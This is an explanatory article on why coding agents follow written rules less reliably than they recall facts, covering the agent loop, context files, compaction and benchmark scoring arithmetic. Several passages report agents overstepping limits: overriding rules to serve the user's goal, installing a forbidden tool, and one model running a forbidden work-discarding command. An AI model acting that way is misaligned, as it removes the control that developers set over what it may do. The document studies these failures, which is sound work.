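# Why language models follow instructions unevenly across knowledge and agentic tasks

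## How does following an instruction differ from knowing a fact?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, and also agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and sees the result before choosing the next one. Programmers now give agents whole software tasks, usually with rules attached. A rule, which researchers also call a constraint, limits how the agent may do a task and is separate from the task itself.

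Models that answer hard factual questions correctly, and can repeat a rule when asked, often still break that rule while they work. Researchers spent much of 2025 and 2026 measuring how often this happens and looking for the cause. Whether this is surprising depends on how models recall facts and how they follow instructions.

### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, short chunks of text that each have a number. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: software translates the input into a sequence of these numbers, the model generates new ones, and software translates those back into text. For each new token the model computes

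p(next token | all tokens so far, weights)

that is, a probability for every token it could produce next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again with a text one token longer. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusted. They stay fixed while people use the model.

Information can therefore come from two places. The name of Australia's capital is in the weights because the training text contained it many times, and training made "Canberra" a likely continuation of the question. Nobody has to supply it. A rule that a team wrote last week for its own project is not in the weights. It can affect the output only if it is in the context window, which is the text available to the model when it produces its next output. The window has a maximum size. According to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, many of its current models accept a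 million tokens.

A rule in the context window can act only by shifting the probabilities of the next tokens. Python programmers often write `print(...)` to display a message, so training makes `print` a likely continuation at many points in a program. A rule against using `print` has to lower that probability at each of those points. This is an against-prior rule, meaning one that requires something other than what the model does without a rule.

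### The agent loop

The programmer Simon Willison describes a coding agent as "LLM + system prompt + tools in a loop". The software that runs the loop, called the harness, supplies the model's prompts and tools and carries out its actions. The model produces only text, including tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file, run a command or take another action. Nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. UT Austin's course *Coding agent fundamentals* distinguishes the model, which chooses the next step, from the harness, which checks the request against its policy, and the operating system, which does the work.

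Take a small web shop written in Python. The project has a context file, a file in which a team writes down rules for agents, and this one holds three:

- use the logging module, never print;
- run the tests before committing;
- do not edit the migrations folder.

Python's standard logging module records messages with a time and a severity level. Committing a change saves it in the project's permanent history. Migrations are scripts that change the database's structure, and a careless edit to an old one can leave two copies of the database with different structures.

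Files like this are common. According to the AGENTS.md website, more than 60,000 open-source projects use that format, which is the most widely shared. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its own version called CLAUDE.md. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of 2,300 context files, in which 69.9% covered implementation details and 62.3% gave commands for building and running the program, but only 14.5% mentioned security.

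A developer now asks the agent to let customers add a gift note to their orders. The harness puts a lot of text before this request, starting with the system prompt, which holds the vendor's standing instructions, and descriptions of the tools. According to Bolin, Codex then adds a note on which folders the agent may write to, the rules from the project's context files, the current folder, and finally the developer's request. Claude Code also delivers the context file after the system prompt, as a user message. Vendors rank these sources of instruction by priority, but the model may still not follow a high-ranked one. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the context file as "context, not enforced configuration".

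The model responds with a tool call, perhaps a search for the code that handles orders. The harness runs the search, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model. Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The three rules therefore stay near the top, while file contents, test output and the model's own earlier messages accumulate below them. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a four-turn example: the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, then reports that they pass. The gift note task might take forty steps. The trace is the record of all the messages, tool calls and file changes, and most research on rule-breaking starts from it.

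When a long session fills the context window, the harness compacts it, replacing earlier parts with a summary so that work can continue. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) presented the company's first model natively trained for compaction, which could work over millions of tokens on a single task. Summaries leave things out, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. Claude Code protects the context file in the project's top folder by rereading it from disk after each compaction. A rule that the developer typed into the chat at step 3 isn't protected this way, and a rule in a subfolder's context file returns only when the agent next works on a file in that subfolder.

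### One question and forty steps

Suppose the developer opens a session and asks what the project's rule on logging is. The answer is one sentence in the context window, and the question names the topic. This is recall, which means correctly producing a fact or restating a rule when someone asks for it. Recall from the weights and recall from the context window are alike in one respect, because in both cases someone asks the question just when the answer is due.

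Nobody asks the agent about the rule during the forty steps. At step 14, the agent might write a function that saves the gift note and has to report a failure. The surrounding code contains no reminder of the rule, and the team wrote the rule before the function existed. At step 22, the agent needs somewhere to store the note. At step 38, the feature appears to work and only needs to be committed. To comply, the agent must act as the rule requires at each of these points, regardless of what it says.

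| Rule | Kind | When it matters | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the logging module, never print | Requirement and prohibition together | Whenever new code reports something | `print` is shorter and very common in Python |
| Run the tests before committing | Requirement | Before each commit | Tests take time and may fail |
| Do not edit the migrations folder | Prohibition | At every change to a file | The gift note needs a new database column |

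A requirement is a rule to do something, and a prohibition is a rule not to do something. Both are standing rules, meaning they apply throughout the session rather than to a single answer.

Psychologists call the human version of this ability prospective memory, which means remembering to carry out an intention at the right later moment, such as posting a letter on the way to work. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) adopts an existing division of it into four processes: forming the intention, retaining it, initiating the action when the occasion comes, and executing it. A question about the logging rule tests retention, but the question itself prompts the model to recall the rule. An agent at step 14 has to retain the rule and initiate the action without that prompt.

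*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) applied the idea to formatting rules, such as writing in capitals or ending on a set phrase. Mittal measured how often models followed a rule in the original prompt, then appended an unrelated task and measured again. With one school-level arithmetic problem added, compliance fell from 89.3% to 78.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 88.9% to 81.9% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 86.1% to 83.6% for o4-mini. The rule had not moved or changed, and it was only a short way back in the prompt. These are older models, though, and writing a single answer is very different from working as an agent with tools.

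*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares recall and action more closely, using the same dialogues for both. In one dialogue, the user mentions early on that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi and, after other talk, writes "I've arrived." The test is whether the model brings up the cello unprompted. In a parallel version, the researchers appended a question asking where the cello was. Leading models answered such questions correctly about 98% of the time, even in dialogues of 100,000 tokens. Unprompted, GPT-4.1 gave the needed reminder in 73% of short dialogues, and in 37% when the user's last message also contained some other request. A model can evidently recall a fact when asked but fail to act on it unprompted in the same dialogue.

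It is less clear how far that carries over to project rules. No user in these dialogues had asked for a reminder, so a model could fail by misjudging what the user wanted, which is different from disobeying a written rule. A stronger model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, also closed most of the gap in the short dialogues, giving 98% of the reminders. But this came with false alarms. When the danger had already passed and the right response was not to mention it, the model was correct only 44% of the time.

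An instruction can also apply many times in a session, whereas a recall question gives the model only one chance to fail. If the gift-note feature has twelve places where the code reports something, and the agent follows the logging rule at each with probability 0.98, the chance that it never uses `print` is 0.98^12, or about 0.78. This assumes that the twelve choices are independent, which they probably are not, since a model tends to continue in the style of the code it has just written.

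Scores also depend on how researchers count. Suppose the agent obeys the rules on logging and migrations but skips the tests. Its per-rule success, the share of individual rules it obeyed, is two thirds. Its all-rules success, the share of turns or tasks in which it obeyed every rule, is zero. A simple program can check some rules by looking for a stray `print` or a change in the migrations folder. For vaguer rules, such as "keep functions simple", researchers often use a judge model, a second language model that checks the trace or the code for violations.

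### Five ways in which a rule can fail

Suppose the developer finds a `print` in the finished code, or a changed file in the migrations folder. Either violation has at least five possible explanations. Each is a hypothesis to check against the trace or by experiment, and several may be true at once.

The rule may never have reached the model. Codex joins a project's context files together and by default stops adding them once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, so a rule beyond the limit has no effect. In September 2026, a developer, suwa_nobu, put a different passphrase in each context file, barred Claude Code from opening files, and asked it to list every passphrase in its instructions (*Claude Code が AGENTS.md を読むようになった。ただし1回目のセッションでは読まれない*). Adding a file of personal notes called CLAUDE.local.md was enough to stop the team's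 AGENTS.md from loading. Asking the agent to restate its instructions, which OpenAI also recommends, is a good way to check whether a rule has loaded. This tests recall, so it doesn't show whether the agent will comply.

A rule can also reach the model and later drop out of the context. If the developer mentioned the migrations folder only in the chat, a compaction at step 20 could remove the rule two steps before it mattered. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that the odds of a violation were about twice as high for rules that the latest summary omitted as for rules that it still stated. One can test for this failure by searching the text that the model could see when it broke the rule. Researchers use the term constraint drift when a model follows a rule less reliably over the course of a session, and a rule dropping out of the context is only one possible cause.

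Sometimes a model writes `print` even though the rule against it is in the context window and nothing conflicts with that rule. If the model also restates the rule correctly at about the same point in the session, this is a knows-but-violates case, and studies have recorded many. A correct restatement rules out the simplest kind of forgetting, but it does not show that the rule influenced the tokens of the new function. It also does not show whether the model failed to use the rule or set it aside for a reason.

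Another aim or instruction may well provide such a reason. The gift note needs a database column, and the quickest way to get one may be to edit a script in the forbidden folder. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) analyses a real case in which an agent had a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific one not to install a certain tool, and installed it. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated workplaces, agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule. Stated reasons are weak evidence about causes, so a better test is to remove the competing aim, here by asking for a feature that needs no new column, and see whether the violations stop.

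Finally, an agent may apply the rule under a false belief about the files or the machine. In the gift-note session, the agent runs the tests at step 30 and edits two more files. Compaction then produces a summary saying that all tests pass, and at step 38 the agent commits as though it had followed the rule. So far, the evidence that false beliefs matter comes mainly from failed tasks rather than broken rules. *Failure as a Process* (2026) traced 1,184 failed runs of coding agents to their decisive errors and attributed 30.7% of those errors to a false premise about the task or the environment. Compaction can introduce such premises. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), 26 of 35 summaries from one compaction method wrongly stated, without qualification, that a certain change to a program was impossible. Some agents recovered from such a summary within a few dozen steps, so a false statement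 in the context does not determine what the agent will do. Repeating the rule about tests would probably not help in the gift-note session, because the agent's record shows that it has already run them, so the fix to try would be correcting that record.

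## How is rule-following measured, and is the gap with factual recall an effect of scoring?

All five explanations assume that there is a gap to explain, but part of it may come from how researchers score the models. On a factual benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method), a model usually answers one question at a time and gets one mark for each. On an agent benchmark, researchers may mark a whole task as failed because the agent broke one of thirty rules. A model that was as reliable at following each rule as at answering each question would still score much lower on the agent benchmark.

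### From formatting rules to agent prompts

The best-known test of instruction following is IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) to avoid relying on human graders, who are slow and expensive, or model graders, whose mistakes affect the score. It therefore uses only rules that a short script can check, such as writing at least 400 words, using no commas, or ending with an exact phrase. IFEval has 25 rule types and 541 prompts, each of which adds one or more rules to an ordinary request.

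Scripts also make mistakes. If the rule is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text comparison fails because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser score, for which the script also checks versions of the response with the formatting marks, first line or last line removed, and accepts the response if any version passes. This accepts more responses that follow the rule, but also some that break it, such as one that exceeds a word limit until the script removes its first line. GPT-4, the better of the two models they tested, followed 83.6% of individual rules under strict scoring and 85.4% under loose scoring. It followed every rule in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

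Researchers still use IFEval. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses it alongside IFBench, a newer and harder set with 58 rule types. But an IFEval rule is very different from a project's rule on logging, because it applies to one answer and the user states it in the same message as the request.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, used the kind of prompt that agents receive in practice. They collected the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from GitHub (including the coding tool Cursor) and 10 from companies, and paired them with user requests that human annotators had rewritten to sound realistic. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules each, compared with their count of 36 words and 1.5 rules for IFEval's prompts.

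A simple script can't check many of these rules. To check that an abstract had at least 100 words, for example, Qi and colleagues used a judge model to find the abstract and a script to count the words. For rules on tone or completeness, they used the judge model alone. OpenAI's o1-mini followed the largest share of rules, 59.8%, while the open model QwQ-32B had the largest share of instructions in which it followed every rule, 27.2%. GPT-4o, which scored 87.0% on IFEval, followed only 58.5% of the rules here. Among instructions over 6,000 words, no model followed every rule in more than a handful.

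Models did especially badly on conditional rules, which apply only in certain circumstances. Even the stronger models followed only about 35% to 42% of them. Qi and colleagues took the conditional rules that four models had broken, deleted the condition so that the rule always applied, and ran the models again. In more than 30% of cases, the model now followed the rule, so it had been able to do what the rule required but had failed to recognise that the condition was met. An agent faces a similar problem at step 14 of the gift-note task.

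An important limit of AGENTIF is that the models wrote a single response to each instruction, and no software carried out their tool calls. The benchmark therefore tests whether models can follow the instructions given to agents, which is easier to measure than what an agent does over forty steps. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025.

### Outcomes and process

When an agent acts, researchers can check the result or the steps the agent took. Most coding benchmarks check the result by running tests on the finished program. In the web shop, such a test could save a gift note and read it back. It would pass whether or not the agent had run the project's own tests before committing, because the finished files don't show the order of events. To check the process, researchers look for that order in the trace. Either method works for some rules. For example, a change in the migrations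 folder is visible in the finished files unless the agent later undid it.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores agents by outcomes alone. Agents handle customer-service requests for a shop or an airline under a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent can change orders and bookings in a database. The researchers wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one correct final database. A script compares the agent's final database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. This scoring is fast and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment. But Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass even if it returned an item without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires.

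They also removed the policy from the prompt to see how much the agents relied on it. GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it seems to have handled most of those it got right by common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and refunds are harder to guess, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent can evidently look obedient because the rules match what it would have done anyway. To test whether a rule has any effect, researchers need to either remove it and compare the results or use a rule that goes against the model's habits.

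Process checks avoid the first problem, but they require somebody to list in advance what to look for. A person or, more often, a judge model then has to read the traces, which may run to hundreds of pages.

### OctoBench

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied process checks to coding agents on a large scale. It has 217 tasks in 34 packaged software environments, and agents work in one of three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo or Droid). Annotators wrote 72 tasks by hand and used a model to expand the set. The rules come from up to seven sources: the system prompt, reminders that the harness inserts during the session, the user's request, the project's context file, skill files (instructions for a particular procedure), memory files with notes on earlier progress, and tool descriptions. The annotators made sure the sources did not contradict each other, so an agent could in principle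 satisfy all of them.

Ding and colleagues first had an agent running on GPT-5.1 do each task 16 times to provide material for the checklists. GPT-5.1 then read the traces and proposed yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent had read a file before explaining it. After duplicates were merged and people and models reviewed the checks together, there were 7,098, an average of 32.7 per task. Eight other models then attempted every task three times while a logger recorded all of each model's inputs and outputs. Three judge models marked each check separately, and the researchers averaged their verdicts, leaving out checks whose condition never arose.

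The models passed 79.8% to 85.6% of the checks, but they passed every check in only 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both measures.

Ding and colleagues describe their results as a systematic gap between solving the task and following the rules. Their data support this less clearly than one might expect. They ran no tests on the finished code, so they have no separate measure of whether an agent solved the task. The checklist also mixes the two. About 79% of the checks concern formats, styles and policies, and most of the rest concern whether the agent wrote, tested or explained what the user had asked for. The nearest substitute is to compare checks that come from the user's request with checks that come from the system prompt. In Claude Code the results were:

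| Model | Every check passed: user's request | Every check passed: system prompt | Single checks passed: user's request | Single checks passed: system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 44.0% | 84.1% | 86.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 67.8% | 36.4% | 86.6% | 84.4% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 62.6% | 18.9% | 83.7% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.4% | 31.8% | 76.2% | 82.9% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 58.2% | 27.2% | 80.5% | 81.3% |
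| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 57.9% | 27.4% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 34.6% | 76.6% | 83.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 56.3% | 24.2% | 81.6% | 79.1% |

When an agent must pass every check, all eight models do far better on the user's request than on the system prompt. When each check is scored separately, the difference almost disappears, and for five of the eight models it reverses. The most likely reason is that system prompts produce more checks per task, which gives the agent more chances to fail, though Ding and colleagues do not publish that breakdown. At least on this substitute measure, much of the gap between solving the task and obeying the rules depends on how the checks are scored.

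Other differences remain when the measure changes. In Claude Code, the models passed 90% to 98% of individual checks from the project's context file, but only 22% to 68% of those from skill files. Results also varied by harness. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 28.4% of tasks in Claude Code, 20.0% in Kilo and 40.2% in Droid, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 16.7%, 4.4% and 7.8%. These results are not directly comparable across harnesses, because the Droid results include no skill or memory checks. For most models, though not Claude Opus 4.5, success also fell as the number of turns rose. Longer sessions also tend to involve harder tasks, so this alone doesn't show that length caused the drop.

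In each of a separate set of 32 tasks, Ding and colleagues placed one deliberate contradiction between two sources of instructions. Agents usually gave the project's context file the lowest priority. Depending on the model, they followed the user over it in 67% to 96% of cases and the system prompt over it in 61% to 94%. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, the models shared no common order of priority and followed the system prompt in 36% to 60% of cases. The stakes made some difference. When the system prompt forbade a command that discards saved work and the user asked for it, six of the eight models never ran it. ChatGLM-4.6 ran it every time, sometimes after checking the state of the project.

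The three judge models ranked the agents almost identically, and no agent moved by more than one place. Two human experts who marked about 200 checks agreed with each other 91.0% of the time and with the judge 81.5% of the time on average. That sample contained equal numbers of passes and fails, which makes it harder than the benchmark as a whole, but the results still suggest a fair amount of judge error. Such error affects the strict score much more. With about 33 checks per task, if a judge wrongly failed just 2% of the checks that an agent had passed, a perfect agent would get full marks on only about half of its tasks (0.98^33 ≈ 0.51). Some of the checks are also flawed. In an audit, just over 95% were clear, grounded in the instructions and free of overlap with other checks, so a typical task could still contain one or two flawed ones.

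### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a score

The sum about the judge applies to agents too. Suppose n rules apply to a task, the agent obeys rule i with probability p_i, and obeying one rule makes it neither more nor less likely to obey another. The probability that it obeys all of them is then the product

P(all rules obeyed) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

and if every rule has the same probability p, this is p^n. With 13 rules and a per-rule success of 95%, all-rules success is 0.95^13, or about 0.51. With a per-rule success of 80%, it is 0.80^13, or about 0.055. (The 80% and the 13 rules are figures from MTAC-IFBench, a benchmark of longer sessions that a later section covers.) If each of the 13 rules comes up seven times in a session, the agent has 91 chances to fail. Even at 98% reliability it would get through without a violation only about 16% of the time, since 0.98^91 is about 0.16.

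Real failures are not independent, which can change all-rules success a lot. Given only the average per-rule success p across n rules, all-rules success can be anywhere from 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, up to p. It is lowest when the violations are spread across as many tasks as possible, and highest when they all fall in the same tasks. For 13 rules at 95%, the range is 0.35 to 0.95.

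Suppose an agent has thirteen rules to follow in each task. It follows 98% of them in three quarters of its tasks and only 26% in the rest, for an average of 80%. If violations were independent, it would follow every rule in 5.5% of tasks, but it does so in about 58%, because most of the violations fall in the bad tasks. Now suppose a different agent follows twelve rules perfectly and always breaks the thirteenth. Its per-rule success is higher, at 92%, but its all-rules success is zero. A low all-rules score can therefore mean that an agent is generally unreliable or that it always breaks one particular rule, and these problems call for different remedies. A later section uses another benchmark, Harness-IF, to look at which kinds of rule agents break most.

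Comparing the published scores with p^n gives an estimate of how strongly failures cluster. The predictions below are rough because they use each benchmark's average number of rules.

| Benchmark and model | Per-rule success | Rules or checks per task | All-rules success if independent | All-rules success observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, GPT-4 | 83.6% | 1.5 | 76% | 76.9% |
| AGENTIF, o1-mini | 59.8% | 11.9 | 0.2% | 26.9% |
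| OctoBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 32.7 | 0.6% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench, MiniMax-M2 | 80.3% | 32.7 | 0.1% | 9.8% |

The prediction is almost exact for IFEval, although prompts with so few rules leave little room for error. On the other two benchmarks, observed success is far higher than independence predicts. Some of this comes from conditional rules that never applied and from tasks with fewer rules than average. But even if only seven of AGENTIF's twelve rules applied in a typical case, the prediction for o1-mini would be under 3%, so failures must cluster heavily in certain tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had about as many chances to fail on the 33 checks in an OctoBench task as it would have had on eight independent ones. The formula p^n is therefore a poor forecast of how often an agent follows every rule, though it correctly predicts that success falls as rules are added.

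### Where factual recall stands in 2026

The factual recall side of the comparison is also weaker than it sounds. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of factual recall across economically important fields, in which a model can answer or decline. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer. An overall index from −100 to 100 rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals.

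Late in 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. If a wrong answer lowers the index by as much as a correct one raises it, the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%. So when it didn't know the answer, it guessed more often than it declined. Progress has been fast. The previous leader on accuracy, Claude Fable 5.1, had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, which by the same calculation means about 24% wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro, which led before that, had an accuracy of 56% and an index of 16, or about 40% wrong answers.

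Knowing more facts does not by itself make a model less likely to state false ones. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but a much smaller model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%. At one point the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

Ding and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, which allows a direct but crude comparison. The model recalled 56% of the facts in AA-Omniscience and passed 80.9% of the checks in OctoBench. Scored item by item, it followed instructions better than it recalled facts. This mostly reflects how hard the items were. Benchmark designers choose factual questions that models get wrong, because a test that every model passes is useless, while many OctoBench checks are easy. With easier factual questions, the order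 would reverse. Comparing averages from two unrelated benchmarks can therefore produce a gap in either direction.

Rankings are a little more informative, because they don't depend on how hard a benchmark is overall. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of one set of factual questions correctly from memory, compared with 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on OctoBench, passing every check in 28.1% of tasks, compared with 14.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. So knowing more does not seem to make a model better at following rules. But two models are thin evidence, and Claude models of that period guessed less than their rivals, which may have lowered Claude's recall score.

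### Asking for the same result every time

A fairer comparison would require single answers to succeed every time, as agents must. In their work on τ-bench, Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed. Programmers often report pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which makes sense when somebody can test the attempts and keep the best. But a customer who wants a refund gets only one attempt, and the company needs it to work for every customer.

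To estimate it, one runs a task n times and counts the successes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21, because only 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain no failure. Its pass@4 is 1, since with only two failures, any four runs include a success.

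GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was higher because the agent could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and repeating a task that it always gets right doesn't lower the score. More recent agents have the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents have to make exact changes in real software products, the leading model, Kimi-K3, solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 58.8% all three times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that consistency has also improved more slowly than accuracy on several agent benchmarks.

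In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to single answers. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. They asked each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter test, at 92.4%.

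Small differences between models grow under this scoring rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on whole families. The test involved no agent loop, long session or standing rule, so stricter scoring alone can make a strong model look unreliable.

The results also show that failures cluster within individual questions. Gemini 4 Carbon got 95.6% of single answers right, so if its attempts were independent, it would get all 16 right 49% of the time. It actually did so 80.5% of the time, mostly because it tends to get the same question right every time or wrong every time. Failures clustered much less across variants. If the four variants failed independently of each other, the family score would be 77.4%, only about three points below the actual score. The 16 attempts at four questions were therefore close to four independent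 chances to fail. If agents behave similarly, adding a different rule would lower their success rate more than having the same rule come up again. Nobody has shown that they do, and an agent's repeated decisions take place in changing surroundings, unlike repeated attempts at a fixed question.

These numbers are not a good measure of factual recall, because nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during the writing. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but nobody measured how consistent they were. One category is relevant to rule-following, with 13 families of strict formatting rules and prohibitions that require a model to suppress its natural output. Letting the models reason for longer raised their family score in this category by 28.5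 points on average, compared with about 2 points for counting objects in images. So, at least in single answers, models often break rules that go against their natural output, even though they can follow them when they take more time.

### How much of the gap arithmetic explains

The most relevant kind of recall is recall from the context window, because that is where the rules are. In TriggerBench, leading models recalled information from the context window about 98% of the time when asked directly. In OctoBench, Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 28% of tasks. The first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole tasks, which exaggerates the 70-point gap between them. On single checks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86%, which reduces the gap to about 12 points. The same calculation for MiniMax-M2 reduces the gap from 88 points to 18. By this comparison, all-or-nothing scoring accounts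 for about four fifths of the apparent gap.

One can also hold recall to the agents' standard. If a model had to answer 33 questions about its context and got each one right 98% of the time, it would answer all of them correctly in about 51% of cases if its failures were independent, and in about 85% if they clustered as heavily as Claude Opus 4.5's did in OctoBench. Both figures are well above 28%. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies a difference in per-item reliability but cannot create one, and a modest difference per rule is enough to make most tasks fail.

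This matters beyond scoring because users often need an agent to follow every rule. A team that forbids changes to old migrations gains little from an agent that changes one but obeys the other 32 rules. All-rules success is the right measure for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, though per-rule success is better for testing whether models are worse at obeying rules than at recalling them.

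The remaining 12 to 18 points could still have several causes other than a weak link between knowing a rule and acting on it. Judge models make mistakes, some checks are flawed, and some measure the quality of the work rather than compliance with a rule. The recall figure also comes from different models answering questions about ordinary dialogues, so it doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.5 could have restated 98% of the rules in its OctoBench tasks. Some of those rules were in skill files that it may never have opened.

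To settle this, researchers have to measure recall and compliance for the same rule, in the same session and at about the same point, and score both one rule at a time. They can then use the two averages to calculate the minimum share of cases in which an agent restated a rule correctly but broke it. If an agent restates a rule correctly in 98% of cases and obeys it in 86%, it breaks the rule in 14% and fails to restate it in only 2%, so it must have restated the rule and broken it in at least 12%. Researchers can't draw this conclusion when the averages come from separate benchmarks. DriftBench, which the section on forgetting covers, pairs the two measurements in this way. Asking an agent to restate a rule, such as the logging rule, can affect whether it complies, because its answer puts the rule at the end of its context. Researchers can avoid this by copying the session, asking the question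 in the copy and letting the original continue.

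## How often do coding agents follow a project's written rules?

OctoBench uses tasks designed to test agents. Researchers can also measure compliance by checking code that agents contributed to real projects against those projects' written rules. Voria and colleagues did this for 268 public projects on GitHub. They matched 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. The agents were GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, and the researchers kept only commits whose records clearly identified an agent as the author.

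### From written rules to scripts

Voria and colleagues used language models to write a separate script to check each rule, because checking thousands by hand would have taken too long. A small model first extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the context files. It kept the 6,552 that were stated outright, called for a concrete action, and would leave evidence in the changed files or the commit's description. An instruction such as "run the linter" (a program that looks for likely mistakes in code) doesn't meet the last condition, because nothing in the finished files shows whether the agent ran it.

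For each remaining rule, a second model wrote ten candidate scripts and invented ten pairs of commits, one obeying the rule and one breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another of the ten scripts succeeded on mostly the same pairs. They obtained a script for 4,123 rules. They then ran each script only on commits that touched a relevant type of file, since a rule about Python code doesn't apply to a commit that only changes a settings file. Half of the rules had no such commit. The results therefore cover 2,053 rules, about 14% of the original candidates, and 18,594 checks.

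On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but few rules were near this average. Agents always followed 54.4% of the rules, never followed 37.3%, and followed the remaining 8.3% in only some of the applicable commits.

Some of this split is inevitable, because the typical rule had only three applicable commits and 540 rules had just one, so those 540 could only score 0% or 100%. But chance can't explain all of it. If agents had followed every rule at random 60% of the time, a rule with three commits would have scored 0% or 100% in 28% of cases (0.6^3 + 0.4^3), and a rule with more commits less often. The actual share was 87.3% among rules with at least three commits and 86.2% among those with at least five. Agents seem to follow some rules consistently and break others consistently, like the imaginary agent that follows twelve rules perfectly and always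 breaks the thirteenth. If so, a team that checks a few rules and finds no violations has learned little about the others.

Some rules may appear in the "never" group because their scripts were wrong. When one of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand, only 67 (71.3%) tested what the rule required. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file as the rule itself. Suppose a project asks for descriptive test names and gives `test_saves_gift_note` as an example. A script that requires this exact name would fail nearly every commit, and the rule would look like one that agents never follow. If 28.7% of the 2,053 scripts were wrong and every error produced false failures, they would account for 589 of the 766 rules in the "never" group. The true number is almost certainly lower, because other errors make agents look more compliant than they are. For example,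 62.3% of the accepted scripts report compliance when they run on a commit unrelated to the rule, and the filter for file types removes only some of these cases. Voria and colleagues could not determine which bias is larger, so the 60% average is a rough estimate, and the share of rules that agents never follow is even less certain.

Compliance also varied by type of rule. These are the categories with at least 40 rules:

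| Category | Rules checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
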